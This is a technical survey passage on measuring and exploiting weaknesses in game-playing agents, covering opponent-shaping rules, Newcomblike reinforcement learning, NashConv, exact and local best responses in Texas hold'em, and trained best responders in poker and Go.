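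In *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games*, Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026) used trial and error to discover a learning rule, DUOS, which changes an agent's policy after every match using only the agent's payoffs and the moves it has seen. In the iterated prisoner's dilemma, a naive learner facing DUOS ended up cooperating in 92.9% of rounds, while DUOS cooperated in 16.4%. When the researchers replayed the matches with DUOS's final policy fixed from the start, the naive learner cooperated in only 14.1% of rounds. The gain therefore came from how DUOS changed its policy over time, unlike in the two-by-two game, where the commitment is fixed. Two copies of DUOS cooperated with each other in 99.8% of their final rounds.

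DUOS had the highest average score in the prisoner's dilemma tournament even though it lost six of its eight pairings. This is possible in a general-sum game, where a player who wins 2.10 to 1.30 earns less than one who draws 3 to 3. DUOS did less well in Chicken, where two drivers head towards each other and each does best by going straight while the other swerves. A commitment helps only if the other player is willing to follow, but M-FOS and SHAPER, a related shaping method, both went straight. DUOS did not yield either, and most rounds against them ended in a crash that earned both players nothing. Lee and colleagues suggest that M-FOS and SHAPER had learned mainly to exploit, because they trained only against naive learners.

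DUOS ranked first overall in Lee and colleagues' tournament, but only four methods played all five games, and in the most complex game DUOS had learned little more than ordinary reinforcement learning did. They also left out LOQA and the method of Duque and colleagues because they tried to reproduce both and failed.

The researchers also trained DUOS against exploiters, adding a new one in each of six rounds. Each exploiter maximised its own payoff, but in the training mix the researchers gave more weight to those against which DUOS earned less. In matching pennies the two criteria coincide, and the training reduced DUOS's exploitability from 0.376 to 0.144. In the prisoner's dilemma they can differ, because the exploiter that earns the most need not be the one that lowers DUOS's payoff the most.

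### Environments that depend on the policy

Other drivers may learn that a self-driving car is cautious and start cutting in front of it. *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) uses this example to introduce decision problems in which rewards depend on the agent's policy as well as on its action. If an experiment made the car drive carefully on some days and aggressively on others, chosen at random, other drivers could not tell the days apart. The experiment would therefore not show how they would treat a car they knew to be careful every day.

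These problems take their name from Newcomb's problem, a puzzle about an agent whose choice someone has predicted. In the paper's version, the agent can take one box or two. Taking two always yields 5 more than taking one, but both payoffs grow with the probability that the agent's policy takes one box. An agent that always takes one box gets 10, while one that always takes two gets 5.

Bell and colleagues study value-based learners, such as Q-learning agents, that increasingly choose the action with the highest estimated value. They call a policy ratifiable if every action it takes is optimal given that the agent is following that policy. Their main theorem is that if such a learner's estimates become accurate and its policy converges, the policy it converges to must be ratifiable. In Newcomb's problem only taking two boxes is ratifiable, so the learner can't converge to the better policy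 of taking one. The same applies to the commitment game with the smooth response above, where Up always earns one point more than Down, so the only ratifiable policy is q = 0.

Bell and colleagues note that in a zero-sum game against an opponent who sees the policy and plays a best response, a policy can be ratifiable only if it has the best possible worst case. This is the counterpart of the vanishing gradient term. It means that a learner that estimates action values can settle only on an optimal policy.

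A learning agent may never settle on a policy. Bell and colleagues prove that a ratifiable policy exists whenever rewards and transitions depend continuously on the policy. But they construct a three-action problem whose only ratifiable policy is to choose uniformly, and in which a broad class of learners almost surely never converges. Near the uniform policy, learning pushes the agent away from it. They suspect that these learners also fail to converge in a version of rock-paper-scissors where a loss scores −10, a win scores 1, and the opponent uses the same probabilities as the agent. Their simulations support this, but they have not proved it.

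One remedy is to estimate the value of whole policies instead of single actions. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) cites Bell and colleagues' results as a reason to do this, and implements an agent for problems with a single state. In the commitment game, a learner could commit to several values of q, wait for the column player to respond to each, and compare the results. This is easy with one number to choose, but a policy for a large game has far too many possible settings to try this way.

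### How causal diagrams show the dependence

A causal diagram has a node for each variable and an arrow from each cause to its effects. In diagrams of games, some nodes stand for decisions and payoffs. A fixed opponent can appear as a chance node, while a strategic opponent needs a decision node. In *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (2023), Hammond, Fox and colleagues add a node for the rule behind each decision. An arrow from one player's rule to another's means the second player takes the first one's rule into account when choosing her own.

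The extra nodes separate two kinds of intervention. A post-policy intervention changes what a player does after everyone has chosen a rule, so the other players' rules stay fixed. A pre-policy intervention changes a player's rule before the others choose theirs, so they can respond. NashConv measures post-policy deviations, whereas a Stackelberg commitment is a pre-policy intervention. At the equilibrium of the commitment game, switching to q = 0.5 lowers the row player's payoff from 1 to 0.5 if the column player stays on Left, and raises it to 2.5 if she responds.

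Hammond and colleagues illustrate the difference with a job market. Half the workers are hard-working and half are lazy, and a firm sees only whether they went to university. A job adds 5 to a worker's payoff, while going to university subtracts 1 for a hard worker and 2 for a lazy one. In one equilibrium, everyone goes to university, and the firm hires every graduate and would hire someone without a degree at most 60% of the time. Suppose a lottery instead sends each worker to university with probability one half. If the firm keeps its old rule, workers average between 1.75 and 3.25, depending on how often it hires non-graduates. If the firm learns of the lottery first, it hires everyone because a degree no longer carries any information, and workers average 4.25.

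### What NashConv guarantees with more players

With any number of players, a NashConv of zero still means that the policies form a Nash equilibrium, and a small NashConv means that no player can gain more than that amount by changing only their own policy.

A NashConv of zero does not show whether the equilibrium is a good one. In a coordination game that Bell and colleagues use, two players earn 2 each if both choose *a*, 1 each if both choose *b*, and nothing if they differ. Both of these matching choices are equilibria. In a third equilibrium, each player chooses *a* with probability 1/3 and earns 2/3 on average. NashConv is zero in all three cases.

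The protection that an equilibrium policy gives in a two-player zero-sum game does not extend to zero-sum games with three players. Suppose three players each show heads or tails. If all three match, nobody pays. Otherwise the odd one out pays 1 to each of the others. Everyone showing heads is an equilibrium, and so is everyone showing tails, because anyone who switched alone would lose 2. But if player 1 shows heads while the other two show tails, player 1 loses 2 a round, even though each player is following a policy from some equilibrium.

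Players 2 and 3 could bring this about by switching from heads to tails together, and each would gain 1. NashConv does not reflect this joint switch because it is computed from one player's deviation at a time. Player 1 cannot fully protect herself by mixing. If she shows heads half the time, two opponents who both show tails still take an average of 1 a round from her, and no other policy guarantees her a smaller loss. But when all three players toss fair coins independently, each averages 0 and NashConv is again zero.

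## Exact best responses and lower bounds in Texas hold'em

For years, nobody could compute exploitability for a version of poker that people actually play.

In Texas hold'em each player receives two private cards, and a round of betting follows. The dealer turns up three public cards, then a fourth, then a fifth, with another round of betting after each step. If nobody folds, the player with the best five-card hand from her own cards and the public ones wins the pot. Limit hold'em fixes the size of every bet and allows at most four raises a round. In no-limit hold'em a player may bet any number of her remaining chips.

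The Annual Computer Poker Competition began in 2006 with two-player limit hold'em. Most of the successful entrants tried to approximate a Nash equilibrium, but researchers could judge them only by their matches against one another. The game has 9.17 × 10¹⁷ states. Johanson and colleagues calculated that the usual best-response computation would take ten years at three billion states a second. In 2011 they reduced the time to about a day.

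### How the exact calculation became feasible

Suppose the responder reaches the end of a game holding two aces. To value this ending, it needs to know, for each hand the opponent might hold, the probability that the opponent's frozen policy would have bet as it did. These probabilities would be the same if the responder held two fours, because the opponent cannot see the responder's cards, but the conventional method looks them up again for every hand the responder could have.

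Johanson and colleagues' program instead walks through the public states, which contain only what an onlooker could see. It passes down a list of probabilities, one for each of the 1,326 two-card hands the opponent might hold, and returns a list of values, one for each hand the responder might hold. It combines the lists of values as the conventional method combines single values, except that it picks the best action separately for each of the responder's hands. The researchers estimated that this reordering alone made the calculation about 110 times faster.

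At a showdown each player may hold any of 1,081 hands, so there are over a million pairs to compare. The program avoids comparing every pair by sorting the hands by strength. As it moves up the list, it keeps running totals of the probability that the opponent's hand is weaker, equal or stronger. These totals include some impossible hands, since two players cannot hold the same card. The program therefore subtracts all opposing hands that contain either of the responder's cards, then adds back the hand that contains both, because it was subtracted twice. This gives the same answer as comparing every pair and runs 7.7 times faster.

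Many deals also differ only in their suits. A two of hearts is worth as much as a two of spades until other cards of one suit appear. The program groups these deals, evaluates one from each group, and weights the result by the group's size. This shrinks the public tree by a factor of 21.5, but it is valid only if the frozen policy treats all the deals in a group alike.

The remaining work splits into independent subgames. Seven betting sequences lead from the first round to the second, and there are 1,755 essentially different sets of three public cards, so each seat has 12,285 subgames. Each subgame takes about 4.5 minutes, so both seats together take 76 days of processor time, or just over a day on 72 processors.

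None of these steps is an approximation, so the results are exact up to rounding. A player who always calls has an exploitability of 1,163 mbb/g, and a player who always raises has an exploitability of 3,698 mbb/g. The second figure matches an independent calculation that a poker player posted on a forum in 2007.

### Exploitability against match results

With the developers' cooperation, Johanson and colleagues measured the exploitability of seven programs from the 2010 competition. The table also gives each program's result against Rockhopper, the top-ranked entrant. All figures are in mbb/g.

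| Program | Result against Rockhopper | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|
| Hyperborean.IRO | −3 ± 2 | 135 |
| Hyperborean.TBR | −1 ± 4 | 141 |
| GGValuta | −7 ± 2 | 237 |
| Rockhopper | 0 | 300 |
| GS6.IRO | −37 ± 6 | 318 |
| PULPO | −9 ± 2 | 399 |
| Littlerock | −77 ± 5 | 422 |

Rockhopper was more than twice as exploitable as either version of Hyperborean, but neither version could beat it. PULPO was the second most exploitable of the seven programs, yet it lost to Rockhopper by only 9 mbb/g and won the bankroll event, which is scored by total winnings against all other entrants. It plays a pure policy that is more exploitable but wins more from weak programs.

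All seven did better in the worst case than a player who always folds, who loses 750. The best of them could still lose 135, more than 2.5 times what a professional aims to win. Johanson and colleagues thought it unlikely that an opponent could win that much without knowing the whole policy in advance.

### Solving a smaller game

Limit hold'em has 3.19 × 10¹⁴ decision points, too many for the competition programs to handle one by one. Their developers instead solved an abstraction, a smaller game that merges similar situations. One common method ranks hands by expected strength and divides them into equal groups, or buckets. The program then plays every hand in a bucket the same way.

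Many teams solved the smaller game with counterfactual regret minimization (CFR), in which a program repeatedly plays against itself. At each decision point, the program adds up its regret for each action, which is roughly how much more it would have earned by always choosing that action there. It picks actions in proportion to their positive regrets. The average of its policies over all the repetitions approaches a Nash equilibrium.

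That equilibrium of the smaller game protects the program against any opponent who sorts cards into the same buckets, but a real opponent can distinguish hands within a bucket and play them differently. Researchers had already found toy poker games in which a finer abstraction made the resulting policy far more exploitable. Johanson and colleagues looked for this effect in limit hold'em and instead found that larger abstractions lowered exploitability with each of four abstraction methods, though with diminishing returns.

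They did find a different problem when they followed single training runs. Exploitability in the real game fell quickly at first and then slowly climbed, while exploitability in the smaller game kept falling. They compare this to overfitting, where a model keeps improving on its training data while getting worse on new data. A developer who measured progress only in the smaller game would have kept training and made the program more exploitable in the real one.

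Another experiment suggests that the equilibrium of the smaller game isn't always the least exploitable policy available in it. The researchers solved versions of the game that paid the winner a bonus, which leads to more aggressive play. In one abstraction, the ordinary equilibrium had an exploitability of 267.2 mbb/g in the full game, compared with 261.2 for the policy trained with a 4% bonus. They suggested that the bonus may mask some of the errors caused by abstraction, but did not establish why it helps.

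### Limit hold'em, essentially solved

In *Heads-up Limit Hold'em Poker is Solved* (2015), Bowling, Burch and colleagues reported a policy for the full game with an exploitability of 0.986 mbb/g. They computed the policy without merging any strategically different hands.

CFR+ is a variant of CFR that updates the whole game on every pass, while most versions sample parts of it. It also never lets an action's total regret fall below zero, so the program returns to an action that has done badly for a long time as soon as it proves useful. In ordinary CFR, the program doesn't try such an action again until its total regret has risen back above zero.

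The computation ran for 68.5 days on 200 machines with 24 processor cores each, or about 900 core-years. Storing the policy and the regrets uncompressed would have required 262 terabytes, so the researchers compressed them to about 11 terabytes. They then used the exact best-response method of 2011 to confirm the policy's exploitability.

Bowling and colleagues called the game "essentially" solved because a lifetime of play could not reliably distinguish their policy from a perfect one. They imagine an opponent who plays a flawless best response for 200 games an hour, 12 hours a day, for 70 years. That comes to about 61 million games. The result of a single game has a standard deviation of about 5 big blinds, so chance alone can shift the average by

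1.64 × 5 / √61,320,000 ≈ 0.00105 big blinds per game

in either direction, with a 5% probability of a larger shift in the policy's favour. If the policy's exploitability is below about 1 mbb/g, the opponent therefore still has at least a one-in-twenty chance of finishing behind.

The same calculation bounds the value of the dealer's seat. As dealer, the policy earns at least 87.7 mbb/g against any opponent. When it plays the other seat, no dealer can earn more than 89.7 mbb/g against it, so the value of the game to the dealer must lie between these two figures. The gap of 2.0 is the policy's NashConv, which is twice its exploitability of 0.986, allowing for rounding.

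Researchers could also use the finished program, Cepheus, as a nearly perfect fixed opponent. The extended version of *Heads-Up Limit Hold'em Poker Is Solved* (Bowling, Burch and colleagues, 2017) reports the results of two-million-game matches between Cepheus and older programs, again in mbb/g.

| Program | Exploitability | Loss to Cepheus |
|---|---|---|
| Polaris 2008 | 235 | 22.2 ± 2.6 |
| Hyperborean 2009 | 441 | 18.9 ± 2.6 |
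| Hyperborean 2010 | 135 | 10.8 ± 2.5 |
| Hyperborean 2011 | 106 | 8.0 ± 2.4 |
| CFR-BR 2012 | 37 | 9.2 ± 2.6 |

Hyperborean 2009 was nearly twice as exploitable as Polaris 2008 but lost slightly less to Cepheus. Hyperborean's developers had solved their abstraction in separate fragments, which allowed much finer distinctions between hands but gave no guarantee about the worst case. Losses this small take long matches to measure, because the margin of error in an ordinary match of 100,000 games would be 31 mbb/g, more than any program in the table lost.

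CFR-BR used the same abstraction as Hyperborean 2011 but was trained to find the policy in that abstraction with the lowest exploitability in the real game. This reduced exploitability from 106 to 37, so about two-thirds of the earlier program's exploitability came from its training rather than from the abstraction. The two programs' results in matches against Cepheus were indistinguishable.

### Local best response in no-limit hold'em

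No-limit hold'em can have more than 10¹⁶⁰ decision points, far too many to compute an exact best response. In *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots*, Lisý and Bowling (2016) proposed local best response (LBR), a substitute that takes little computation. LBR plays actual hands against the policy and chooses each action by a simple calculation.

LBR first infers the opponent's likely cards from her actions, as the responder with the queen did in Leduc. At the start of a hand, every pair that contains neither of LBR's cards is equally likely. After each of the opponent's actions, LBR multiplies the probability of each pair by the probability that the policy takes that action with that pair, then rescales the results to add up to 1. These probabilities are exact because LBR can query the policy for every possible hand.

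To choose an action, LBR looks one step ahead. It assumes that the opponent may fold in reply, but that otherwise neither player will bet again. Let *w* be LBR's chance of winning at showdown and *c* the cost of calling. For a further bet of *b*, let *f* be the chance that the opponent folds and *w′* LBR's chance of winning against the hands that stay in. Folding is worth 0, and

value of calling = w × pot − (1 − w) × c

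value of betting = f × pot + (1 − f) × ( w′ × (pot + b) − (1 − w′) × (c + b) )

Suppose the pot holds 10 big blinds, local best response (LBR) has nothing to call, and its chance of winning is 40%. Checking is worth 4 big blinds. If LBR bets 10, the opponent folds 60% of the time, and LBR wins 25% of the hands in which the opponent calls. The bet is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (0.25 × 20 − 0.75 × 10) = 5 big blinds, which is more than checking, so LBR bluffs.

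LBR follows the rules of the game without access to the opponent's cards, so its winnings are a lower bound on exploitability, subject to sampling error. Lisý and Bowling tested two older versions of Hyperborean and the programs that placed second and third in 2016, Slumbot and Act1. They varied which bets LBR could make and whether it could make them in all four rounds or only in the last two. In the latter case, it only checked or called in the first two rounds. The table gives LBR's winnings in mbb/g, with margins of error between about 50 and 150.

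| Bets available | Rounds | Hyperborean 2013 | Hyperborean 2014 | Slumbot | Act1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (fold or call) | All | 1,048 | 721 | 522 | 407 |
| Size of the pot, or all-in | Last two | 4,040 | 3,852 | 4,020 | 2,597 |
| 56 sizes | All | 619 | 574 | 763 | 2,429 |
| 56 sizes | Last two | 5,062 | 4,675 | 3,763 | 3,302 |

With its best settings, LBR won more than 3,000 mbb/g from every program. Against its worst opponent, each program would have lost at most a quarter as much by folding every hand. In the 2016 competition, the top three programs had beaten one another by less than 24 mbb/g in each match. Slumbot had beaten Act1, but LBR won more from Slumbot than from Act1. Slumbot still may not be the more exploitable of the two, because LBR's winnings are only lower bounds on exploitability.

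Extra options can't hurt a true best responder, which can ignore them, but they can reduce LBR's winnings. Against both versions of Hyperborean, LBR won less with 56 bet sizes in every round than when it could only fold or call. Against Slumbot, it won less in the last two rounds with 56 sizes than with two. Lisý and Bowling explain that LBR is greedy. It makes large bets before it has learned much about the opponent's cards, or makes the opponent fold before putting more money in the pot.

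Local best response (LBR) can win much less than the true best response, even against a player who always calls. The best response to this player is to wait for the last public card and then bet everything if the chance of winning is above one half. With stacks of 200 big blinds, this wins about 50 big blinds a hand. LBR wins 34 because it bets everything as soon as its chance of winning exceeds one half, even if more cards are to come. If it may bet only in the last round, it wins the full 50.

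LBR may also fail to find any weakness in an exploitable program. Lisý and Bowling tested a program that distinguishes every hand but was trained with only two bet sizes, the pot and all-in. Restricted to those sizes, LBR lost 536 mbb/g, although an exact best response under the same restriction wins 90. With 56 sizes allowed in the last two rounds, LBR won 2,403. The program treats an unfamiliar bet like a similar one it knows, and LBR exploited the mismatch. Against each of the Hyperborean programs, LBR won over 4,700 mbb/g even when it used only bets from that program's own abstraction, so those losses came from the way the programs grouped cards.

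### Winning more from weak players without becoming easy to beat

An equilibrium policy in poker profits from weak players' mistakes, whereas one in rock-paper-scissors earns nothing from them. Visitors to a public website played more than 3.5 million games against Cepheus and lost an average of 170 mbb/g. Bowling and colleagues also ranked the regular visitors by skill using half of their games and measured their losses on the other half, so that luck would not distort the result. The weakest fifth lost 225 mbb/g and the strongest fifth lost 87 mbb/g.

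Johanson, Zinkevich and Bowling (2007) found in *Computing Robust Counter-Strategies* that a best response can win a lot from the opponent it was fitted to but may fail badly against others. They observed seven limit hold'em programs for up to five million hands each, built a model of each one and computed a best response to it within an abstraction. The response to a program called A80 won 1,048 mbb/g from it but lost 557 to A60, even though the best response to A60 won 2,170 from that program. Across all the opponents, an approximate equilibrium policy won 56 on average, while none of the seven best responses averaged more than 3.

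The restricted Nash response is the responder's equilibrium policy in a modified game, where the opponent must follow a given model with probability *p* and may otherwise play anything. At *p* = 0 it is an ordinary equilibrium policy, at *p* = 1 it is a best response to the model, and values in between are a compromise between the two. For any *p* above zero, no other policy with the same or lower exploitability earns more against the model.

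Against the 40/30/30 rock-paper-scissors player, the restricted Nash response is the uniform policy when *p* is below about 0.83. Between about 0.83 and 0.95, it is to play rock a third of the time and paper two-thirds, which earns 0.067 a round against that player and has an exploitability of 0.33. Above about 0.95, it is to always play paper, which earns 0.1 but has an exploitability of 1. The rock-and-paper policy therefore keeps two-thirds of the profit with a third of the exploitability. Johanson and colleagues found the same kind of curve in poker, where giving up a little profit against the model greatly reduced exploitability.

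The opponent model can also be part of a neural network. In *AlphaExploitem*, Murgoci, Spaan and Oren (2026) trained an agent that reads the record of earlier hands against the same opponent. It trained against past versions of itself and a set of hand-written weak players. In Leduc it won about 1.0 big blind a hand from these weak players, compared with 0.5 for an agent trained only by self-play. In Kuhn poker, a game with three cards, the figures were about 0.38 and 0.03. In Leduc the advantage carried over to weak players it hadn't met in training, though these too were hand-written and never adapted.

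Murgoci and colleagues also report that the agent lost no ground against equilibrium opponents, though that is a weak test of its exploitability.

Li and Huang (2026), in *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits*, instead limit exploitability directly. Their agent starts with an equilibrium policy and counts the opponent's actions. It treats a habit as real only when the observed frequency differs from equilibrium play by more than a set margin, after allowing for sampling error. It then builds a cautious model from the confirmed habits and computes a restricted response. Before using this new policy, the agent measures its exploitability by computing an exact best response to it. If the exploitability exceeds a fixed limit, the agent tries a lower *p*. The agent may therefore profit less if its model is wrong, but its expected loss cannot exceed the limit.

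With a perfect model of one Leduc player who called too often, a restricted response at *p* = 0.5 earned 46% of the best response's profit with 6% of its exploitability. In the main test, the agent had to learn how each of 24 scripted opponents played over 800 hands, with an exploitability limit of 0.15 chips a hand. By the end it was earning 0.209 chips a hand. A second method, which waits for proof of a profit before switching to a full best response, earned 0.034. A third chose by coin toss between the equilibrium policy and a best response to the model. It earned 0.227, but its exploitability reached 2.04, more than 13 times the limit. The agent stayed within its limit in all 36,000 hands that Li and Huang checked against adaptive opponents, across three small games.

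This caution limited the agent's winnings. A perfectly informed best responder would have earned 1.169 chips a hand, more than five times as much as the agent did. The agent made a reliable profit against only 13 of the 24 opponents, mostly because 800 hands did not provide enough evidence. In a separate test with 12 opponents whose errors were small and spread across many decisions, it moved away from equilibrium play against one of them after 800 hands and against seven after 5,000.

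The safety check takes about 3 milliseconds in Leduc. In limit hold'em, the 2011 method would need 76 days of processor time for each candidate policy. In no-limit hold'em, a candidate would fail the check if LBR won more than the budget from it, but a low LBR score would not show that the candidate was safe.

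## Approximating exploitability by training a best responder

Local best response values the rest of a hand with a rule written for poker, so it does not carry over easily to other games. In *Approximate Exploitability* (drafted in 2020, published in 2022), Timbers and colleagues replace the rule with a neural network that learns how much each situation is worth by playing against the frozen policy. Their responder, ISMCTS-BR, closely follows AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that learned chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself, using a neural network and Monte Carlo tree search. ISMCTS-BR instead trains against a single opponent that never changes.

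### Searching against a frozen policy

Before each move, the responder simulates many continuations of the game. Each simulation starts by sampling the opponent's hand according to the exact odds given the opponent's actions so far. For the Leduc responder who held a queen and faced a raise, the odds of a king were three to one, so 75% of the simulations should give the opponent a king. If the responder ignored the raise and sampled evenly from the five unseen cards, only 40% would, and it would call too often. Standard tree search for games with hidden information does not sample from the correct odds, and Timbers and colleagues point out that it therefore does not converge to a best response, however long it runs.

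The simulation then plays the game forward. On the frozen policy's turn, the program looks up the policy's probabilities and draws an action from them. On the responder's turn, it tries the action with the highest value of

Q(a) + c × P(a) × √N / (1 + n(a))

Here Q(a) is the average result of earlier simulations that tried action a, P(a) is the probability the network gives it, n(a) is the number of times the search has tried it, N is the total for all actions, and c balances the two terms. The second term is largest for actions that the network gives a high probability but the search has rarely tried. The program pools these statistics over all the cards the opponent might hold, because the responder cannot choose one action against a king and another against a jack. A simulation stops when the game ends or when it reaches a new situation, where the network estimates the result.

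AlphaZero's search uses the same formula for both sides, so it assumes that the opponent is also looking for good moves. ISMCTS-BR assumes only that the opponent follows the frozen policy, so it can steer towards positions that a careful opponent would win but this policy plays badly.

Finished games train the network. Suppose the network predicted a result v and gave each action a the probability p(a), while the game ended with result z and the search spent a share s(a) of its simulations on action a. Training then reduces

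(z − v)² − Σ s(a) × ln p(a)

plus a small penalty on large network weights. The squared term pulls the prediction towards the actual result. The sum pulls the network's probabilities towards the search's choices, so the next search starts from better guesses.

The method requires access to the policy's probabilities and a list of possible hidden states that is short enough to store. If a program reveals only the action it takes, a tester can estimate the probabilities by querying it repeatedly or training a second network to imitate it. The responder may win less if these estimates are slightly wrong, but its average winnings in real games are still a lower bound on what a best responder would win.

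### Checks against exact values

Timbers and colleagues first tested the responder where they knew the exact answer. Against uniformly random play in Leduc, it won 98% of what a best response would. The figure was 95% to 97% in small versions of Goofspiel, in which players bid cards for prizes, and 96% to 99% on small maps of Scotland Yard, a board game about chasing a hidden fugitive. They also tested it against policies made by stopping CFR+ after 10 iterations, which are more sensible than random play but still exploitable. In the same Goofspiel and Scotland Yard games, the responder found 94.9% to 99.9% of these policies' NashConv.

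For limit hold'em, the table compares the NashConv estimates from the trained responder and from local best response (LBR) with the exact values, all in mbb/g.

| Frozen policy | LBR | Trained responder | Exact NashConv |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always fold | 1,500 | 1,500 | 1,500 |
| Always call | 2,310 | 2,270 | 2,330 |
| Uniformly random | 5,690 | 7,960 | 8,800 |

LBR's assumption that nobody will bet again suits an opponent who always calls. It fails against random play, where LBR finds 65% of the exact value and the trained responder finds 90%. The 2020 draft of the paper names different variants of hold'em in the table's caption and the text. The published version specifies limit hold'em. This fits the exact results of Johanson and colleagues, because the figure for always calling is twice the 1,163 they computed.

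The trained responder did less well against Slumbot, the no-limit program that LBR had beaten heavily. It won 1,259 mbb/g from a reproduction of the 2016 version. This is more than LBR won from the original when LBR could choose freely in all four rounds, but less than a third of the 4,020 mbb/g LBR won when it had to check or call in the first two. If the reproduction is faithful, the trained responder missed most of a weakness that a simple program had already exposed using one restriction chosen by poker experts.

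A strong player who has not adapted to the policy can also miss much of its weakness. In the 2020 draft, the near-equilibrium Leduc program won 0.72 chips a game against an agent trained by advantage actor-critic (A2C), a standard reinforcement learning method. This was about 30% of what a best responder could have won. An exact calculation showed that the agent was slightly more exploitable than a player who picks legal actions at random, which a tester who saw only the 0.72 would have had no reason to suspect.

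### Why a failed search is not evidence of safety

If the responder wins a lot, and the result is not due to sampling error, the policy has a weakness that can be located in the game records. If the responder wins little, either the policy is sound or the responder has learned badly, and the score alone is not enough to tell which.

Training often fails because the responder has nothing to learn from. In chess and Go, the only reward comes at the end of the game. A responder that loses every game receives the same reward whatever it does, so its network learns to predict a loss from every position and its search has no basis for ranking moves. The 2020 draft describes chess runs in which the responder found no exploits for this reason.

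Suppose a program plays perfectly unless its opponent makes one particular sequence of ten moves, after which it always loses. With ten legal moves each time, a responder that explores at random would need about 10 billion games to find the sequence. If the responder gets no reward for playing the first nine moves correctly, learning doesn't shorten the search. The program is maximally exploitable, but almost any test with a practical compute budget would find no weakness.

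The Go experiments show how much the result can depend on the training. Timbers and colleagues trained two AlphaZero agents that differed in how they learned to evaluate positions. One, labelled MSE, learned to predict the final result of the game, while the other, TD25, learned from its own estimates 25 steps later. TD25 won about 77% of the games between them. Each agent used 800 visits per move, meaning that its tree search examined 800 positions. In its own search, the responder modelled the agent using only the move probabilities from the agent's network, because running a full search for every simulated reply would have required several hundred times as much computation.

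By the end of training, the responder won roughly 40% of its games against TD25 and 20% against MSE. Timbers and colleagues conclude that MSE is less exploitable even though it loses to TD25, and warn that developers who chose between the two by playing them against each other would miss this.

The figures do not establish that. An exact copy of either agent, playing each colour equally often, would win half its games against the original, so win rates of 40% and 20% are weaker lower bounds than the 50% a tester could get without training a responder. TD25 also wins 77% of its games against MSE, far more than the trained responder did. The experiment shows only that this responder, with this much training, had more trouble learning to beat MSE.

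The researchers then started the responder against easier opponents. It first played AlphaZero with a single visit per move, and continued from the same network against 10, 50, 100, 200, 400 and finally 800 visits. A weaker version loses some games even to a beginner, which gives the responder something to learn from. With this curriculum, the responder won around 90% of its games, exposing a weakness that the earlier runs had missed.

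### Measuring how hard the exploit is to find

In a deterministic game such as chess, a best response to a program that never randomises either beats it every time or never does. A chess program with one flaw is therefore as exploitable as one that always resigns, and almost every program short of perfect play may get the same score. This is a serious objection to using exploitability in these games.

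Timbers and colleagues reply that learning a best response also measures how much training it takes to find the exploit. Their example is two Leduc policies with nearly the same exploitability. A player who always folds loses 1 chip a game, and the policy that CFR+ produces after seven iterations loses 1.01 to a best responder. Any responder that bets wins the chip from the player who always folds. The CFR+ policy has no such obvious flaw, and the training curves show that the responder took longer to exploit it.

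However, training time also depends on the responder. In Go, a losing responder began to win when it faced the same agents in a different order. Against Slumbot, a little poker knowledge helped the responder more than a large amount of computation. Training time can therefore be used to compare two policies only if the same responder trains against both in the same way. Even then, the policy that takes longer to beat may be harder only for that kind of responder.

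The need for a long search offers little lasting protection if others can copy the exploit once one attacker finds it. Timbers and colleagues suggest that developers may reasonably give more weight to an agent's results in ordinary matches if adversaries have few chances to probe it.

Where an exact best response can be calculated, training a responder takes far longer. According to the 2020 draft, an exact best response in Leduc takes 30 microseconds and a trained one takes 150 seconds, about five million times as long. For large games, the draft lists 64 TPUs (Google's chips for neural networks) for playing the games and 4 for training the network, all running for a day. The published experiments each used roughly 128 chips for play and 4 for training. Each run had 100,000 training steps of 2,048 examples, an eighth as many steps as the original AlphaZero setup.

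### Fixed budgets and repeated searches

Recent studies often use a responder that learns without tree search, which takes less compute. They train it with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a widely used method that shifts a policy towards actions that did better than expected and limits how far it moves in each update. Because the result depends on how much the responder trains, researchers who compare several policies give each one's responder the same amount of training.

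In *NashPG*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2025) use this approach to evaluate a method that trains a policy while pulling it towards a reference policy, and periodically replaces the reference with the current policy. In Liar's Dice, Battleship and no-limit hold'em, they train a PPO responder against each finished policy for 10,000 updates, which is 4% of the maximum of 250,000 used to train the policies. They describe the result as a lower bound on exploitability whose accuracy depends on how well the responder learns.

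They therefore also play the finished policies against each other. NashPG has a positive average score against all four rival methods in all three games, although two of its results against magnetic mirror descent (MMD), the closest rival, are too small to distinguish from zero. These matches rank the methods in broadly the same order as approximate exploitability does, which makes it less likely that the responders' scores are mostly noise. However, neither test would reveal a flaw that none of the responders or rivals trigger.

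Such matches can also reveal an undertrained responder. If any rival wins more from a policy than its trained responder did, the responder fell short of a best response, as happened with MSE in Go. The responder should score at least zero on average, because a copy of the policy would do so when the players alternate seats. Testers can also try the responder on crude policies with known best responses, a check that Timbers and colleagues found particularly useful during development. These tests can prove that a responder is inadequate, but not that it is good enough.

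Reinforcement learning results also vary with the random seed, the number that determines the network's starting weights and the random choices during training. In *NashDreamer*, Holeček and Lisý (2026) therefore train ten PPO responders in each seat, for 3,000 steps each. They test every responder over 100,000 games, keep the highest score in each seat and add the two. Each score estimates a lower bound on what the best response could win, so the highest is the most informative, and an average would be pulled down by the less successful responders.

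Taking the highest responder score can inflate the estimate by chance, as it did for the uniform player in the repeated rock-paper-scissors experiments. This error is small here because the tests are long. If payoffs lie between −1 and 1, the standard error over 100,000 games is at most about 0.003. With ten equally good responders, the highest score would on average be about 1.5 standard errors too high, which adds at most 0.01 to the sum over both seats. Scoring the winning responder on a fresh set of games would remove this bias.

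NashDreamer learns a model of the game and uses it to generate practice games, so that a policy needs fewer real ones. Holeček and Lisý combined it with two existing training methods, MMD and regularized Nash dynamics (R-NaD), which was used to train a strong program for the board game Stratego. In a 13-card version of Goofspiel, R-NaD alone reached an approximate NashConv of 0.356, while R-NaD inside NashDreamer reached 0.168. They saw no difference in win rates when the finished policies played each other. They consider the fitted opponents a more reliable test, because a match only measures strength against one particular opponent.

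A trained responder gives only a lower bound on a policy's exploitability, so comparing two policies this way can rank them in the wrong order. For example, if the responder wins 0.2 from policy A and 0.3 from policy B, A looks less exploitable, but the best responses might win 0.6 from A and 0.4 from B. Holeček and Lisý therefore warn that their figures can be compared only with others obtained on the same budget, not with exact NashConv values.

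Even at this modest scale, evaluating one policy takes 20 responders and 60,000 training steps in total, while the policy itself trained on at most 30,000 batches of data. The study evaluates 300 policies (five methods, ten training runs of each, three checkpoints and two games), which requires 6,000 responders.

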